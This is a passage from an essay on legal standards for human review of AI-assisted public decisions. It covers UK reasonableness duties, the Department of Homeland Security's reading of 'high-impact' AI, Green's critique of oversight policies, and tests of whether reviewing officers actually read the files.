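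In a 2014 case about the remains of Richard III, the court explained that an authority decides for itself what to investigate and how far. Under the Wednesbury standard, a judge will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made, not merely because further inquiry would have been sensible. In *Balajigari*, a 2019 immigration case, the Court of Appeal added that relevant information matters more when an authority has wider discretion.

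Huq argues that this duty extends to AI advice. If a recommendation materially influences a decision, the authority should look into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case, and investigate more thoroughly the more it relies on the system. The law firm Browne Jacobson warns councils in *AI in local decision making* that an authority may struggle to defend a decision if it cannot explain where key inputs came from or how good they are.

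An authority whose officers sign off recommendations quickly could meet this duty more easily than the ICO's criteria. The ICO expects someone to consider every case, whereas this duty allows an authority to investigate a system's reliability once and keep the result up to date. If the benefits office had thoroughly checked 352 simple claims and found no errors, it would have a reasonable basis for spending little time on the next one. An office that had never measured the error rate would have a much weaker defence, however long its officers spent on each file. The duty therefore fits the earlier argument that a good record can justify skipping a check but doesn't justify ignoring evidence the officer has already seen.

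Scholars disagree about how demanding the duty should be. Paul Craig, whose textbook *Administrative Law* Huq discusses, thinks inquiries should be more demanding when AI contributes significantly to a decision. He questions whether the Wednesbury standard is strict enough and suggests closer review where AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because a system's reliability may become central to a rational decision once an authority relies heavily on it. The difference would matter most for an office that had inquired, but poorly, for example by reading the seller's accuracy figure without testing the system on the office's own claims. A judge might accept such an inquiry under the ordinary standard but would have more reason to reject it under Craig's approach.

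### Human review at the Department of Homeland Security

In the United States, human review can determine whether the main federal safeguards apply. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. These practices include an impact assessment, staff training, a way for people to appeal, and human oversight suited to the use. An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of them.

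A system is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a significant effect on rights or safety. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) describes how the Department of Homeland Security applied this test. Several of the department's tools were presumed high-impact under the memorandum, but the department concluded that they were not, because it did not fully rely on their output to decide or act.

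One of these tools is a surveillance tower on the border, which detects people, vehicles and animals in its camera images and alerts agents when it identifies a possible person. The department's explanation is that the AI "merely alerts" agents to something it was trained to detect. This is reasonable for arrests, because an agent who reaches the spot can see whether a person or an animal caused the alert, and the alert itself does not determine anyone's right to stay in the country. If every tool that directed an official's attention were high-impact, agencies would spend a lot of effort assessing devices whose mistakes are easy to notice.

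Froude, a research analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, replies that the tower determines where armed agents go, because they cannot watch the whole border themselves and depend on what the system does and does not flag. Froude also argues that people cannot review an AI's output without being influenced by it.

The general argument is too strong, since the judge in Dane County made much the same decisions with a risk score as without one. Froude's point about the tower is better, because an agent has no independent view of the places from which no alert came, while the judge had a police account of every case. The wording of the memorandum also supports Froude's point, because an output can be "a principal basis" for sending agents somewhere even if the department does not fully rely on it.

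Under the department's reading, even a quick glance by a reviewer might keep a tool out of the high-impact class. The department would then avoid the impact assessment and training requirements that could show whether such glances catch mistakes. The court in SCHUFA took nearly the opposite approach and treated the score as the decision because the people who received it relied on it so heavily.

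### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that rules of this kind can do harm. He claimed that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong, and that requiring oversight anyway makes flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can answer criticism by pointing to the official who signs, and blame the official when something goes wrong.

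The first claim needs qualifying, because child welfare staff in Allegheny County did catch some faulty risk scores. But they had other information about the families, and a rule that merely requires a reviewer does not ensure that the reviewer has such information or enough time. The second claim fits the American dispute well, because the department cites human review as a reason for not applying other safeguards. Zuiderveen Borgesius observed in 2018 that many of the risks of discrimination are similar whether a decision is fully or partly automated.

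Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review that case, and the agency would need democratic approval. Johann Laux also favours institutional remedies in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), but would use them to make human overseers more effective. Laux's proposals include limited terms for overseers, collective decisions and ways to hold overseers to account.

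These proposals put the burden on the people who choose the system and set the caseload, and they can do more about its error rate than a benefits officer can. A panel might learn that the system is wrong on 15% of files and refuse to approve it, or approve it only if officers get more time. But the proposals cannot entirely replace the officer, because a panel could not know that one claimant's payslip explains an odd figure. Panels can also end up rushing their reviews, particularly if an agency sends them dozens of long proposals and expects quick approval.

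### Testing whether a review was real

The UK government could write a more precise test without a new Act. Article 22D lets the Secretary of State make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, that define when human involvement counts as meaningful. The Secretary of State could also use this power to weaken the standard by declaring that a signature is enough. A stricter regulation might look at time spent on each case, override rates, written reasons or audits, but officials or managers could game all four.

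A minimum review time is the easiest requirement to enforce. If the law required an officer to keep each file open for at least five minutes, she could open five at once, wait five minutes and sign them all. She would finish 40 files in 40 minutes, and the log would show at least five minutes for each. Software could limit her to one open file at a time, but it could not make her read it. The rule would also waste time on claims that an experienced officer can settle properly in two minutes.

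Time records are more useful for proving that a review did not happen than for proving that it did. If one officer signed 400 decisions in a seven-hour day, she had an average of 63 seconds for each. The agency could not plausibly claim that she read 50 pages of evidence every time. A regulation could therefore treat very short times as evidence against the agency without treating longer ones as proof of care.

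A minimum override rate would be worse. In the invented office, an officer who accepts every mark unread makes six errors a day. If the law required her to override 10% of marks, she could comply by overriding four at random. On average, she would correct 0.6 wrong marks and spoil 3.4 right ones, raising her errors to 8.8 a day. The target would also penalise offices that bought better systems. A very low override rate, such as the one in the Polish job centres, should only prompt a regulator to ask how often the system is wrong.

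Written reasons used to be some evidence that an officer had thought about a case, because writing them took effort. A language model can now produce a different, plausible paragraph for every file in seconds, so an office could automate the reasons along with the recommendation. The law could require the officer to cite a relevant fact that the recommendation did not mention. This is harder to fake, though the officer might learn to cite the first line of the bank statement every time. Even an insincere reason can be of some use to the claimant. If the letter gives a lack of evidence of rent as the reason, she can send the missing receipt.

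Audit samples directly measure whether wrong recommendations get through, while the other tests provide only indirect evidence. But managers can manipulate the samples. An office could choose easy files, show auditors the original decision so that they tend to agree with it, or reclassify errors as differences of judgment. Someone outside the office should therefore draw the sample at random and hide both the mark and the decision from the auditors. Planted errors have similar weaknesses, since managers can plant obvious ones and colleagues can warn each other.

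As with audits, one person's results are too uncertain, so the law should apply such a test to offices. Suppose officers had to catch at least half of planted errors. The officer in the example would miss about 13 of the 20 planted errors she sees each month, but an officer who just met the standard would miss 13 or more about 13% of the time by chance. An office of ten officers like her would miss 134 out of 200 on average, and an office that met the standard would almost never miss that many by chance.
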